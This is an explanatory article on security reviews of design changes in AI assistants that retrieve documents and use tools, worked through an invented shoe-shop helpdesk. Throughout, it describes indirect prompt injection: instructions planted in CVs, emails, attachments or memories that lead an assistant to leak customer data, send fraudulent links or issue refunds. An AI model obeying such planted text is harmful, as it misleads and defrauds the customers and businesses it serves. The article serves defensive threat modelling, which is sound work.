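# Security review of design changes in AI systems that retrieve documents and use tools

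## What the review examines, and the system used as an example

A security review of a software design looks for ways an attacker could misuse the system. It ends in a written decision on what the team may build, what it has to change, and which remaining risks the owner accepts. The baseline is the last fully reviewed description of the system, including its assumptions and accepted risks. Software keeps changing after the review, and with every change someone has to decide whether the baseline still describes the running system. A delta review checks this by examining only what the change adds, removes or invalidates.

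The systems under review are assistants built on a large language model, a program trained to continue text. Developers commonly extend the model with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and tools. With RAG, the system looks up documents when a user asks a question and adds them to the model's input. Tools are functions outside the model, such as looking up an order or sending an email, that the system runs when the model outputs a call to them. An attacker can use RAG to get text into the model's input, and that text can lead the system to run tools for the attacker's benefit. A change to either RAG or tools can take only a few lines of configuration, so its security risk is easy to underestimate.

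### How a request passes through the system

The example system is an invented helpdesk product that businesses use to answer their customers' emails. A customer of a shoe shop writes that her parcel has not arrived and asks for a refund.

The system first searches for documents that may help. A separate model turns her text into an embedding, a list of numbers (often a thousand or more) that is similar for passages of similar meaning. The developers have already cut the shop's help articles into chunks and stored each chunk's embedding in a vector index, a database that finds the stored lists nearest to a given one. A common measure of nearness is the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as arrows in space. It is higher for two passages about late parcels than for one about late parcels and one about shoe sizes. Comparing every chunk exactly would be slow in a large collection,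 so the search is usually approximate, as in the reference design for such systems in *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026). Similarity search alone doesn't check who may read a passage, so unless developers add that restriction, it can return documents that the user has no right to see.

Ordinary code then assembles the context, which is everything the model receives for one response: the operator's instructions, the customer's email, the retrieved chunks, and any saved memories and tool results. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This text may be a reply for a person or a tool request in a fixed format that gives the tool's name and arguments, such as an order lookup and an order number. A separate program, not the model, reads the request and executes it with credentials the system holds. This step is a good place for checks because they can be written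 in ordinary code that treats the same request the same way every time.

The tool's result goes back into the context and the model runs again. The loop continues until the system reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses. For the shoe shop, the loop might run three times, to look up the order, issue the refund and write the reply. The system then either shows the final output to an employee as a draft or emails it straight to the customer.

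The trace is the stored record of one run, including prompts, retrieved text, tool calls and outputs. Some systems also keep long-term memory, which is text or facts that the system saves in one session and adds to the context of later ones. A stored record can therefore become an input. For example, what the assistant saves about the shoe customer today may shape a reply to her next month.

### Why the model has no dependable line between instructions and data

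The operator's instructions deserve much more trust than a stranger's email. As *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes, however, the system converts both into a single sequence of tokens and processes them with the same network layers.

A similar-looking weakness in databases is SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which separate the user's input from the command so that the database never runs the input as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, warns security staff not to expect the same fix for prompt injection. Inside a language model there is no distinction between data and instructions, only a next token to predict, so there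 may never be an equivalent of the parameterised query.

Indirect prompt injection exploits this gap. An attacker plants instructions in content the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user or operator. David C's example is a job applicant who, without access to the recruiter's software, hides a line in a CV telling it to approve the application. Attackers already try this outside the laboratory. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (2026) reports on emails, analysed by the security company Barracuda, that contained a conventional lure for the recipient and hidden instructions for the assistant that summarises the inbox. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

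Developers try to mark the difference with delimiters around retrieved text, role labels and written warnings. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls these useful engineering practices that do not create a hard security boundary. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer who is speaking more from how a text sounds than from its label, which may be one reason.

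Researchers disagree about how far training can fix this. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia, Gray Swan AI and several universities, conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data. This is unproven, and recent models resist such attacks much better than older ones. A design review can proceed without settling the question. Dehghantanha and Homayoun tell operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. A reviewer who starts from that assumption can work out from the design alone what a fooled model could do with the tools and data it has.

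### Drawing the system and asking what can go wrong

That work starts from a data flow diagram, which shows the parts of a system and, as arrows, the data that moves between them. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends this diagram as a minimum, with each arrow labelled with the type of data and the transfer protocol. Reviewers add the trust boundaries, often as dashed red lines. A trust boundary is a place where data or control passes between parts that differ in who controls them or what they may do. The standard example is the point where the public internet meets a private network. Calls that cross a trust boundary often need authentication and authorisation, and the receiving side may have to validate the data or block it.

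In an assistant with tools, two of these lines matter from the start. Outside content crosses one when it enters the context, and the model's output crosses the other when it reaches anything that executes it. There is less agreement on where the model belongs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun count its weights and system prompt as part of the trusted core, meaning the components whose compromise undermines the system's security. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* puts the model outside that core and compares it to a process that an operating system does not trust. The model proposes actions, and a separate monitor permits or rejects them. This second view is more useful for reviewing changes because its conclusions still hold after a successful injection or a switch to another model.

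The Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement by fifteen practitioners, defines threat modelling under *What is threat modeling?* as analysing representations of a system to highlight security and privacy concerns. The team uses the resulting threat model to answer four questions: what it is working on, what can go wrong, what it will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job.

The opening question, "What are we working on?", is worded in a way that suits the review of changes. Shostack (2024) explains in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* that "working on" is deliberate, because teams that ask what they are "building" tend to analyse the whole product, including finished parts, and revisit old decisions. The UK Home Office's *Threat modelling* guidance likewise tells engineers to work "little and often", starting with changes to architecture and new features.

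The Manifesto warns against overfocusing on one part of a model, since the parts may depend on each other. Shostack acknowledges that some practitioners fear missing "compositional threats", which are visible only in a view of the whole, but he answers that as the view grows, a team can act on a smaller share of its findings. That tradeoff seems fair for ordinary software, but his answer is weaker for an assistant whose sources all enter one context, because a new document source can change what a stranger can make an existing tool do.

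To identify what can go wrong, many teams use STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Microsoft recommends it for novices but cautions that it can miss design flaws that only thinking like an attacker will catch. A well-written threat description includes the attacker, the preconditions, the attacker's action and the consequence. In the invented helpdesk, where the assistant can retrieve a shopper's old emails, one threat might be that the shopper plants an instruction in one of those emails and a later reply discloses another shopper's address.

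### What a design can settle and what only a test can show

A team can settle many security questions before anyone writes code, which Microsoft says is much cheaper than adding security afterwards. For example, if the assistant has no access to a supplier's bank details, a planted instruction can't make it change them. A reviewer can tell from the drawing whether the limit on a refund is in the payment code or only in the model's instructions, and whether a stranger's text can enter a run that is able to send email. The reviewer can also find gaps without running a test, such as a proposal that caps the size of a refund but not the number of refunds one person may get.

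A diagram cannot show how often a model will follow a planted instruction. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* through a public competition in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, all now at least a generation old. The 41 scenarios covered tool use, coding and operating a computer. In most of them, an attack counted as successful only if the model took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it. Of all the attempts, 8,648 succeeded, about 3.2%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were not consistently more robust.

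These frequencies should not be expected in the field. The contestants could see the conversation beforehand and knew the exact action they had to trigger, advantages that real attackers seldom have. But they had only a single turn, so they could not adapt to the assistant's reply within a conversation. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability.

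Newer models resist prompt injection better, though unevenly. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes July figures for the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts: 2.0% against Claude Opus 5, 5.5% against its predecessor Opus 4.8, and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures come from Anthropic's own system card, so a buyer should want them confirmed. If they are roughly right, replacing one model with another can raise or lower the chance of a successful attack tenfold without changing the diagram.

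The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an even better result from the same system card, with no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. That is impressive, but 129 is a small number. If the scenarios are treated as independent trials, attacks with a true success rate of 2.3% would still fail in all 129 about one time in twenty. A helpdesk also doesn't limit an attacker to 15 attempts, since anyone can send another email.

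Such results also go out of date. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan, the security company behind the competition, reran it several times between the end of 2025 and August 2026. The organisers say they plan to write new scenarios and test the latest models each time. Testers also need to measure the right event. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* distinguishes the presence of an injection from the success of an attack. A detector that flags suspicious wording does not show whether the model would have obeyed the injection.

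Government guidance divides the work in the same way. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, says that security starts at the design stage and that unpredictable behaviour makes risks difficult to assess fully before deployment. Microsoft connects the two stages by advising teams to use the threat model as the starting point for the test plan, then test that each mitigation works.

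### The invented helpdesk

The invented product handles 60,000 tickets a month for 400 businesses. Each business is a tenant, meaning a customer organisation that shares the system with others. The people who write to those businesses are the end customers. Version 1 is in service and is the baseline. Version 2 is only a proposal, with four lettered changes.

| Part of the system | Version 1 | Version 2 |
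|---|---|---|
| Retrieved content | Help articles | (a) Also past customer emails and their attachments |
| Index | 400 separate indexes, one per tenant | (b) One shared index with a tenant filter |
| Actions | Drafts replies, which staff send | (c) Reads orders, refunds up to 50 euros, and sends replies unaided on 12,000 tickets a month |
| Long-term memory | None | (d) Remembers each end customer |
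| Traces | Kept for 30 days | No change proposed |

Strangers can already put text into the context in version 1, because every ticket comes from outside. An instruction planted there can do little more than spoil a draft, which an employee reads before sending, and the search covers only one tenant's help articles. Much of that protection exists because version 1 lacks abilities that version 2 adds. Under (a), text that strangers wrote months ago can turn up in the handling of a new ticket. Under (b), a condition in a search query replaces 400 separate indexes as the means of keeping tenants' data apart. Under (c), the reply to one ticket in five goes out without anyone reading it, and the assistant can move money. Under (d), something a customer writes once can carry over into that customer's later conversations. The row for traces also matters, because the period stays at 30 days but the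 traces would now hold old emails, attachments and order data.

Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describes a similar scenario, in which an attacker compromises a component of a support-ticket system and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The guidance also advises organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A 50-euro refund is arguably low-risk, but a customer's order history and old emails are harder to call non-sensitive, so the owner of the invented product would have to justify version 2 against that advice.

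Five questions apply to these four changes, and to any other change in a system of this kind:

1. Does the change move a trust boundary, or send new data or control across an existing one?
2. Could one tenant's data now reach another tenant?
3. What may each tool do, and on whose authority does it act?
4. Which model outputs now take effect before a person has looked at them?
5. What does the system newly store, for how long, and how does someone delete it?

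## Deciding how much of the system a change reopens

A reviewer must choose between no review, a delta review and a full review of a proposed change. The size of the change is a poor guide, since even a complete rewrite of the staff screen may leave every security assumption intact. It is safer to list the baseline's security assumptions, describe the change, mark every assumption it breaks, and choose the depth of review from the result.

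### Writing down what the baseline assumes

A baseline normally has a diagram, a list of threats and a list of accepted risks. It often leaves out assumptions because they seemed too obvious to write down. A useful assumption is specific enough that a later change could make it false. Anyone can check a proposal against "an employee reads every reply before it goes out", whereas "the system is secure" is too vague to check against.

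The record of each accepted risk should also include the assumption the decision depends on. In version 1 of the invented helpdesk, the owner accepted that a planted instruction might spoil a draft, because an employee would read the draft. If the record omits that reason, a later reviewer can't tell that letting the system send replies without an employee reading them reopens the decision.

For the invented helpdesk, the list might look like this:

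| Assumption in version 1 | Under version 2 |
|---|---|
| Only a tenant's staff write what the search can return | Fails: the search also returns customers' old emails |
| A search can open only one tenant's index | Fails: all 400 tenants share an index |
| The assistant reads only the ticket and help articles, and changes nothing | Fails: it reads orders and issues refunds |
| An employee reads every reply before it goes out | Fails for 12,000 tickets a month |
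| One ticket has no effect on a later one | Fails: old emails and memories carry over |
| A trace contains a ticket, some help articles and a draft | Fails: it also contains old emails, attachments and orders |
| The model is the one the team last tested | Holds, unless the team or the provider changes it |

A reviewer who looked only at the four proposed changes could easily miss the row on traces.

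### Describing the change

The reviewer then lists what the change adds, removes or alters among the system's components, connections, actors, data and privileges. Trail of Bits' *Continuous TRAIL*, a security consultancy's advice to clients who have just received a threat model, has four questions for this step:

1. Does the change add a component, such as a service or a third-party integration?
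2. Does it add a trust zone? A new component belongs in an existing zone if someone who gained access to another part of that zone would thereby gain access to it too.
3. Does it introduce a threat actor, such as a new user role?
4. Does it add a connection that crosses from one zone to another?

Every "yes" requires updates. For example, when a change adds a component, the team assigns it to a zone and records each of its data flows and every way an actor could reach it. For each new connection, the team then asks whether the connection violates an earlier assumption, whether it crosses a trust boundary and with what controls, whether actors nobody had considered can use it, and what existing actors gain from it.

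For version 2, the answer to several of these questions is yes. The refund tool, the order lookup and the memory store are new components, and the connection to the payment service crosses between zones. Any shopper could now influence a payment by writing an email, and the only control mentioned in the proposal is the 50-euro cap.

But all four questions ask about additions, and some of the riskiest parts of version 2 are removals. Sending replies unaided takes away the employee who used to read them. The shared index merges zones: whoever got into one of the 400 old indexes had one tenant's articles, and whoever gets into the new one has everybody's. "Does it add a trust zone?" gets a truthful "no". Trail of Bits also tells teams to investigate any significant design change, which would cover these cases, but a hurried developer is more likely to use the four questions. It therefore helps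 to fill in removals explicitly. For the change that lets the assistant act, the entry might read:

- Added: an order lookup, a refund tool, an outgoing mail connection, and credentials for all three.
- Removed: the employee's reading of one reply in five.
- Altered: what a shopper can achieve by writing an email, and what a trace contains.

### Choosing the depth of the review

A change needs no review if it has no entry on that list and breaks no assumption. Correcting a spelling mistake on the staff screen is an example. The team should still record the decision and its reason in one line, because a later reviewer may need to find out when an assumption stopped being true.

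A change that has an entry or breaks an assumption needs at least a delta review. An assumption that nobody can confirm should count as broken. The reviewer follows every attack path that passes through the changed part, including the stretches that run through unchanged parts, because the change may invalidate a piece of the baseline elsewhere in the system. For instance, letting the system send replies on its own reopens the accepted risk about spoiled drafts, even though neither the drafting code nor the help articles have changed.

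A full review is necessary when the reviewer can no longer confidently list the affected paths, and in some other cases, depending on how changes accumulate.

Trail of Bits recommends doing this work twice for big changes, during the design discussion and again before the team considers the change fully implemented. The second pass matters because developers often depart from the design as they build. Trail of Bits also suggests naming one person, such as a security engineer who knows the system, to keep the threat model current.

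### Where the method comes from

Irene Michlin's 2017 AppSec EU talk on incremental threat modelling addressed a slightly different problem, which was how to start on a complex project that is already under way and has no threat model, without a large investment at the beginning. According to Class Central's outline of the talk, Michlin shows the audience a simple architecture and then tells them to "pretend to forget it", so that they analyse the new feature without first modelling everything around it. The outline also includes the caveats "Eventually need the whole picture" and "Eventually is better than upfront". A delta review is easier to start than Michlin's method because a baseline exists, but it must also eventually return to the whole system.

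Izar Tarandach introduced continuous threat modelling at the software company Autodesk in 2018. In *Continuous Threat Modeling*, Tarandach (2025) describes how the whole team builds a baseline and appoints one or more curators to maintain it. Developers then assess every story (a small unit of planned work). If a story has security value, they either fix the problem and document it or pass it to the curator as a candidate finding, which at Autodesk meant labelling the ticket. Otherwise, they carry on. Tarandach warns that the resulting model will be imperfect and that developers tend to mistake his starting checklist for a complete one.

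The method depends on the person who makes a change noticing that it matters. Synopsys suggests that developers on teams that work in short cycles check whether a change lets a threat agent reach assets it could not reach before. Michlin, in *Old Pareto had a chart*, lists a "clear trigger" for a threat-modelling session among the habits of good collaboration between developers and security staff. Under OWASP SAMM, a model for grading software security practices, organisations should define what triggers an update, such as a change of technology or deployment in a new environment. These examples suit ordinary software, but an assistant that retrieves documents and calls tools needs a longer list of triggers.

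### Changes that should trigger a review

Most teams tie security checks to changes in code. A developer opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge new code, and a checklist appears. Trail of Bits suggests adding an "update the threat model" step there if design and coding happen together. In an assistant, however, many of the changes that matter happen somewhere else:

| Change | Why a code-change trigger can miss it | What to ask first |
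|---|---|---|
| New source of documents | An administrator connects a folder or mailbox on a settings page, and the retrieval code stays the same | Who can write to it? |
| New tool, or wider scope for an old one | Someone widens an access token in the other service's console | What does the credential now allow? |
| New model or provider | One configuration value changes, or the same name starts to point to a different model | Do the old attack tests still pass, and where does the data go? |
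| Changed system prompt | Product staff edit the prompt in a database, outside version control | Did a security rule exist only in the prompt? |
| Changed index layout | It looks like performance work, and the test questions get the same answers as before | What keeps tenants apart now? |
| New memory | A developer turns on a feature that a library or provider already supplies | Who can write what a later session reads? |
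| Longer retention | Another team changes a period in the storage or logging service | What else do the records contain by now? |
| Output newly read by a program | The change is in the receiving program, and the assistant stays the same | What can that program do with a false value? |

The last row is perhaps the easiest to overlook. Suppose the invented helpdesk's assistant writes a category such as "complaint" or "damaged goods" on every ticket, and only staff look at it. Then a tenant's accounting team starts importing the category and automatically credits customers whose tickets are marked "damaged goods". A label that was harmless can now be used to move money, even though the helpdesk team has changed nothing.

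*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a law and policy paper, describes a comparable case. A retailer's HR department uses the vendor's settings page to adjust how the system scores job applicants and to lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The risk can change even though the code and training data stay the same.

There should be a trigger for review wherever people make these changes: the settings page, the provider's account and the storage policy. But product staff may edit a system prompt every day, and if each edit requires a meeting, they will soon stop reporting their edits. A short form with the question from the table should be enough for most edits, and only worrying answers need to go to the reviewer.

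### Changes that nobody on the team made

If a team calls a model by a general name, the provider can redirect that name to a newer version while the team's code and configuration stay the same. Calling a dated version prevents this, but only until the provider retires that version and the team has to move to another. Schnurr gives the example of a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model underneath a recruitment system, which significantly alters the system's accuracy even though the employer using it has changed nothing.

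Schnurr's hospital example shows how such a change spreads. One system estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and its score goes to an anaesthesia adviser and a ward alarm. The vendor recalibrates the risk score on newer patients, which improves it for elderly people. The other two systems now receive scores outside the range they were validated on, and the alarm may get worse although nobody has changed it. Each system can pass its own assessment while the combination becomes riskier.

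In the invented helpdesk, a tenant's shop software might start letting shoppers attach a gift message to an order. The order lookup returns the whole order, including the message, so text from strangers now goes straight into the assistant's context through a field that used to contain only the shop's own data. Tool descriptions can also change after approval, a problem covered in the section on tool permissions. Sometimes only attackers' knowledge changes, and Synopsys advises revisiting controls when new intelligence raises the risk from a threat agent.

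None of these changes will appear in a pull request, so the team has to look for them. It can record in each trace the model version that the provider reports, and raise an alert when the version changes. It can also ask providers and tenants for notice of changes, reject unexpected fields in tool results, and run the same set of attack tests on a schedule.

A team needs to run enough tests to detect a change in an attack's success rate. Suppose it makes 200 independent attempts with an attack that fools the model 2% of the time, and raises an alarm if nine or more succeed. By the binomial formula, about one in fifty such tests will give a false alarm. If an update raises the true rate to 5.5%, the team will detect the increase about three times in four. With only 20 attempts, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.4 to 1.1, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

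### Formal rules that turn on change

Regulators have had to decide which changes reopen an assessment too, and they have settled on rather different tests.

The simplest approach is control CM-4 in SP 800-53, the US standards institute NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. myctrl.tools' *CM-4 Impact Analyses* reproduces the current text, which requires organisations to analyse changes for potential security and privacy impacts before implementing them. The control exempts no change, however minor, and applies to low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. Analysts need the skills to judge the change and its consequences, and they review design documents to see how the change might affect existing controls. For high-impact systems, an enhancement reproduced by Open Security Architecture adds that the analysis should take place in a separate test environment. CM-4 does not specify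 how much work each analysis should involve.

FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, sorts changes by type. Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), a provider first asks whether a change is significant at all. A 2025 draft from FedRAMP took its definition from NIST: a change likely to substantively affect a system's security or privacy posture. What the provider must do next depends on the type:

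| Type of change | Duty |
|---|---|
| Change of certification class | New assessment |
| Routine recurring, such as ordinary patching | No formal notification |
| Adaptive, such as a like-for-like replacement that needs some adjustment to procedures | Notify within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative, such as replacing a critical third-party service | Notify 30 and 10 business days before starting, then again after finishing and after verification |

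Until 2026, providers had to ask the government for permission before making significant changes. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) explains that this requirement was dropped because it encouraged companies to build separate government versions of their services and delayed agencies' access to new capabilities. Providers could adopt the current rules from 4 July 2026, and those maintaining a certification must follow them from 1 January 2027, with a grace period. They must keep auditable records of how they classified each change, which is a good habit for any team. An entry dated 13 October 2026 in FedRAMP's preview copy of the rules links this classification step to CM-4.

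The rules include two examples about AI. Adding a model to an approved AI service is adaptive if it doesn't expose federal customer data to new services. Adding an AI capability that affects such data in a different way from existing ones is transformative. Letting the assistant in the invented helpdesk issue refunds and send replies unaided would probably count as transformative. The example about models is less convincing for an assistant with tools because it considers only where the data goes. That matters, but a new model at the same provider can also be several times easier to fool. Under the rules, adaptive changes should not introduce significant new security risks, so a provider would have to reconsider the category if it tested the model and found it weaker, but would have no reason to do so without testing.

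Under the EU's AI Act, a change can require a new assessment if the original one did not account for it. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 3* reproduces the definition of a "substantial modification": a change that was not foreseen or planned in the provider's initial conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, the modified system counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment. The recital makes an exception for systems that keep learning in use if, in Schnurr's terms, the changes were anticipated in the original assessment.

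These duties apply to high-risk systems. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A helpdesk that refunds shoes is unlikely to be a listed use. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Its draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk treat several AI systems that jointly influence a decision as one system. Taking the same approach to modifications would help with Schnurr's hospital case.

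Under the Act's test, as Schnurr points out, providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment, and so how much reassessment comes later. A design team can do the same. The invented helpdesk's baseline could allow the team to switch to another model from the same provider without a new review, provided that attacks succeed in tests less often than a stated rate. A team could pre-approve so much that no change ever triggers a review, so each pre-approved change should have a measurable limit.

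### When small changes add up

The main objection to delta reviews is that a series of small, sensible approvals can produce a system that nobody would have approved at once. An alternative history of the invented helpdesk shows how. Instead of proposing version 2, the team ships three modest releases after version 1:

| Release | Change | Why it passes against the previous release |
|---|---|---|
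| 1.1 | The assistant can look up the orders of the person who wrote the ticket | The sender is entitled to this information, and an employee reads the draft |
| 1.2 | The lookup accepts any order number in the shop, because people often write from a different address than the one they ordered with | Only staff see the drafts, and staff may already see every order |
| 1.3 | The staff screen gets a button that sends all selected drafts | The same employees send the same drafts to the same people |

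Release 1.3 adds no component, zone, actor or connection, so the answers to the four Trail of Bits questions are all no. The team that maintains the staff screen may not think of it as a change to the assistant either. But a stranger can now write in with someone else's order number, and the assistant may put that customer's address in a reply that goes out with forty others without anyone reading it first. The attacker hardly needs a prompt injection. The system now has private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out, the combination that the three-property test in the next section checks for.

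Comparing the releases with the baseline shows the failure. Version 1 relied on two assumptions: the assistant read only the ticket and help articles, and an employee read every reply. Release 1.1 broke the first assumption, which the reviewer accepted because an employee still read every reply. Release 1.3 then removed that check in practice, although the documented process still had a person pressing "send".

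An especially careful reviewer of release 1.3 might have noticed the problem, since a delta review can trace whole paths. But delta reviews are meant to limit the work, and the decision that mattered was in the record of an earlier release. In *Threat Modeling at Scale*, Siddhi and Coles write that teams mostly miss compositional threats, which appear when separately modelled parts are connected, because they have no diagram of the bigger picture. OWASP SAMM's advice for beginners, to look only at newly added functions, can miss these threats too. At its highest maturity level, SAMM adds a regular review of existing threat models, for example every year.

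Small increases in a number can add up in the same way. Suppose version 2 of the invented helpdesk is in service and the team has agreed to review any rise of more than 25% in the replies it sends unaided. Four rises of 20% take the total from 12,000 a month to almost 24,900, but none triggers a review if the team compares each new total with the previous one. If the team compares it with the baseline instead, the second rise triggers a review because the total has grown by 44%.

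Reviewers should compare every change with both the previous release and the baseline. The first comparison shows what is new and keeps the work small. The second shows what has accumulated, which removes the temptation to split a large change into pieces that each look too minor for a full review.

This second comparison gets longer with every release, until the team is doing most of a full review anyway, and usually in a hurry. So it is better to agree beforehand on conditions that force one:

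- The change removes or replaces a control on which accepted risks in several parts of the system depend.
- Half or more of the baseline's assumptions no longer hold.
- The reviewer can't list the affected attack paths, or the diagram no longer matches the running system.
- An incident or a test reveals an attack path that the baseline had ruled out.
- The team has completed five delta reviews, or a year has passed, since the last full review.

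The numbers are a matter of judgement. SAMM's yearly review gives some support to the twelve months, but I found no similar basis for choosing five delta reviews over four or eight. A team that releases daily may want a lower risk threshold and a higher count threshold.

Version 2 needs a full review because it meets two of these conditions. It removes the employee from one ticket in five, and it breaks six of the seven assumptions. Shipping its four changes separately would only delay the full review, because the comparison with the baseline would still include all of them. The delta work can be reused, since the same five questions about these changes make up most of the full review. The rest covers what version 2 leaves unchanged, such as how staff log in.

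### Keeping the baseline usable

This depends on a baseline that people can find and trust. Trail of Bits doesn't expect clients to maintain every table in its reports. While a system is developing, Trail of Bits recommends keeping four things current: trust zones, threat actors, connections between zones, and security-relevant assumptions. Connections between individual components can wait, which saves a lot of work. Once the system is stable, it recommends also updating the components, the paths that threat actors could take, the sensitive data, and the categories of security controls.

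For an assistant, some details belong on the list from the start because they change often and the changes barely show in the code. These are the sources that can enter the context and who can write to them, the tools and their credentials, the versions of the model and the system prompt, the programs that read the output, and the retention periods.

The team should also record how it dealt with each finding and why it chose that remedy or accepted the risk. Microsoft similarly advises teams that release frequently to give the status of each mitigation in the threat model and to account for those that already exist, so that they can focus on the current risk.

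Where the document is stored matters less than whether people will update it there. A text file next to the code, a shared document or a wiki page can all work. The team should edit the threat model after every change, but those edits overwrite the baseline that later changes are compared against. The team therefore needs to keep a frozen copy of the description from the last full review alongside the current one. With version control, labeling the reviewed version is enough.

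### Comparing threat models automatically

If the threat model is a text file, ordinary tools can show what changed between two versions. Michlin lists several programs that work this way. In Threagile, for instance, the team describes data, components, connections and trust boundaries in a structured file, and the program generates diagrams and a threat report. Pytm does something similar with a short Python script, which Tarandach advises saving in the same repository as the code it describes. The comparison covers only what people wrote down, so it won't show a new mailbox that nobody added to the file.

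A newer approach has a language model read the code itself. *Incremental Orchestrator* is a set of instructions for an AI coding assistant that updates an earlier threat model. The old report includes a structured inventory of components, data flows, boundaries, threats and findings, with the source files for each component. The assistant compares the old and new versions of those files, labels each component as unchanged, modified, removed or restructured, and searches separately for new components. It reanalyzes modified components based on the differences. Threats keep their identification numbers, so readers can follow them from report to report. The assistant must check each old threat against the current code, even for unchanged components.

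This is a sensible design, and it would probably catch things that a tired reviewer misses. But it starts with source files, so it can miss changes made elsewhere, such as a provider's model update, an edit to a system prompt stored in a database, or wider permissions given to a token in another company's console. The instructions also class changes to logging and documentation as cosmetic, which leaves the component "unchanged". In an assistant, a logging change may mean that traces start to store customers' attachments, and a documentation file may be what the assistant retrieves. A team that used this tool would have to change those rules.

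Tarandach is sceptical of the whole approach, arguing that a language model asked for a threat model returns recycled material about known issues, some of it invented, although he has built a chatbot for writing pytm scripts. His objection dates from 2025 and may no longer hold, since the models have improved a good deal. *Incremental Orchestrator* gives no measured results that would show whether it does.

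Measured evidence for incremental threat modelling in general is just as scarce. Michlin's slides are subtitled with a promise of 80% of the benefits for 20% of the effort, but this is a slogan based on the Pareto principle, with no data behind it. Tarandach reports how product teams reacted, including the complaint that the method was "still too heavy", but gives no count of threats found or missed. Beozzo's thesis on a new threat-modelling process for agile teams includes a method for evaluating such a process, which others could reuse. No one has yet compared reviewers who examine only the changes with reviewers who examine the whole system, using the same known flaws for both. Until someone does, the case for delta reviews rests on the plausible argument that a limited review done every time is better than a complete one that nobody has time for, with no measure of how much a delta review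 misses.

Whenever a team does a full review, it can estimate the share of flaws that its delta reviews miss. Only flaws introduced after the baseline count, and *Incremental Orchestrator* separates these from older flaws by reading the same files at the baseline version. If the delta reviews found 20 such flaws and the full review finds another 5, the delta reviews missed at least 5 out of 25, or 20%. The true share is probably higher, since the full review will have missed some too. A team with a figure like that should do full reviews more often, and a team whose full reviews find nothing new twice in a row could reasonably do them less often.

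## Redrawing trust boundaries and finding new attack paths

A delta review needs only part of the baseline's data flow diagram. The reviewer starts at each component that the change adds, removes or alters, then follows the arrows back to where content enters the system and forward to where output has an effect. The new diagram includes everything along these paths, even if it hasn't changed. For version 2 of the invented helpdesk, the new diagram leaves out staff login and invoicing.

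Security reviewers call the two ends of such a route the source and the sink. A source is anywhere content enters the context. A sink is anywhere model output has an effect, such as a screen, a message, a payment or a stored record. An attack path runs from a source that an attacker can influence to a sink, or to data the attacker should not reach.

### Labelling sources and sinks

Each source needs a label that names everyone who can write to it, directly or indirectly. For example, labeling an order database "shoppers, through the notes box at checkout" shows that outsiders can write to a source that sounds internal. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish five kinds of attacker: a member of the public who uses the system normally, someone who controls content it reads, someone who tampers with software it depends on, an insider, and someone who has taken over a connected service. A reviewer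 can consider each of them for every source. People who control content are easy to forget because they may never use the system.

A sink's label describes what happens when output arrives there and whether anyone can stop it first. The table below lists the untrusted sources of the invented version 2 as rows and its sinks as columns, with one threat in each cell.

| | Draft (an employee reads it first) | Automatic reply (text leaves the company) | Refund (money leaves the shop) | Memory write (text returns in later sessions) |
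|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ticket text** (anyone with an email address) | The sender spoils a draft | The sender obtains another customer's address | The sender obtains an undeserved refund | The sender plants a false fact for later |
| **Past emails and attachments** (anyone who has ever written to the shop) | An old email misleads the employee | An old email puts a fraudulent link in a reply to someone else | An old email sets off refunds on later tickets | An old email gets into another customer's memory |
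| **Memory** (customers, through what the assistant saves) | A false memory distorts later drafts | A false memory distorts replies that nobody reads | A false memory justifies one refund after another | The assistant saves a false memory again and so prolongs it |

Help articles have no row because only a tenant's staff can write them, as in version 1.

### Counting the paths

Version 1 has one untrusted source, the ticket text, and one sink, the draft, so it has one attack path. Version 2 has three sources and four sinks. All the sources enter the same context, and the model may follow an instruction from any of them, so there are 3 × 4 = 12 paths. The delta review covers the 11 new ones.

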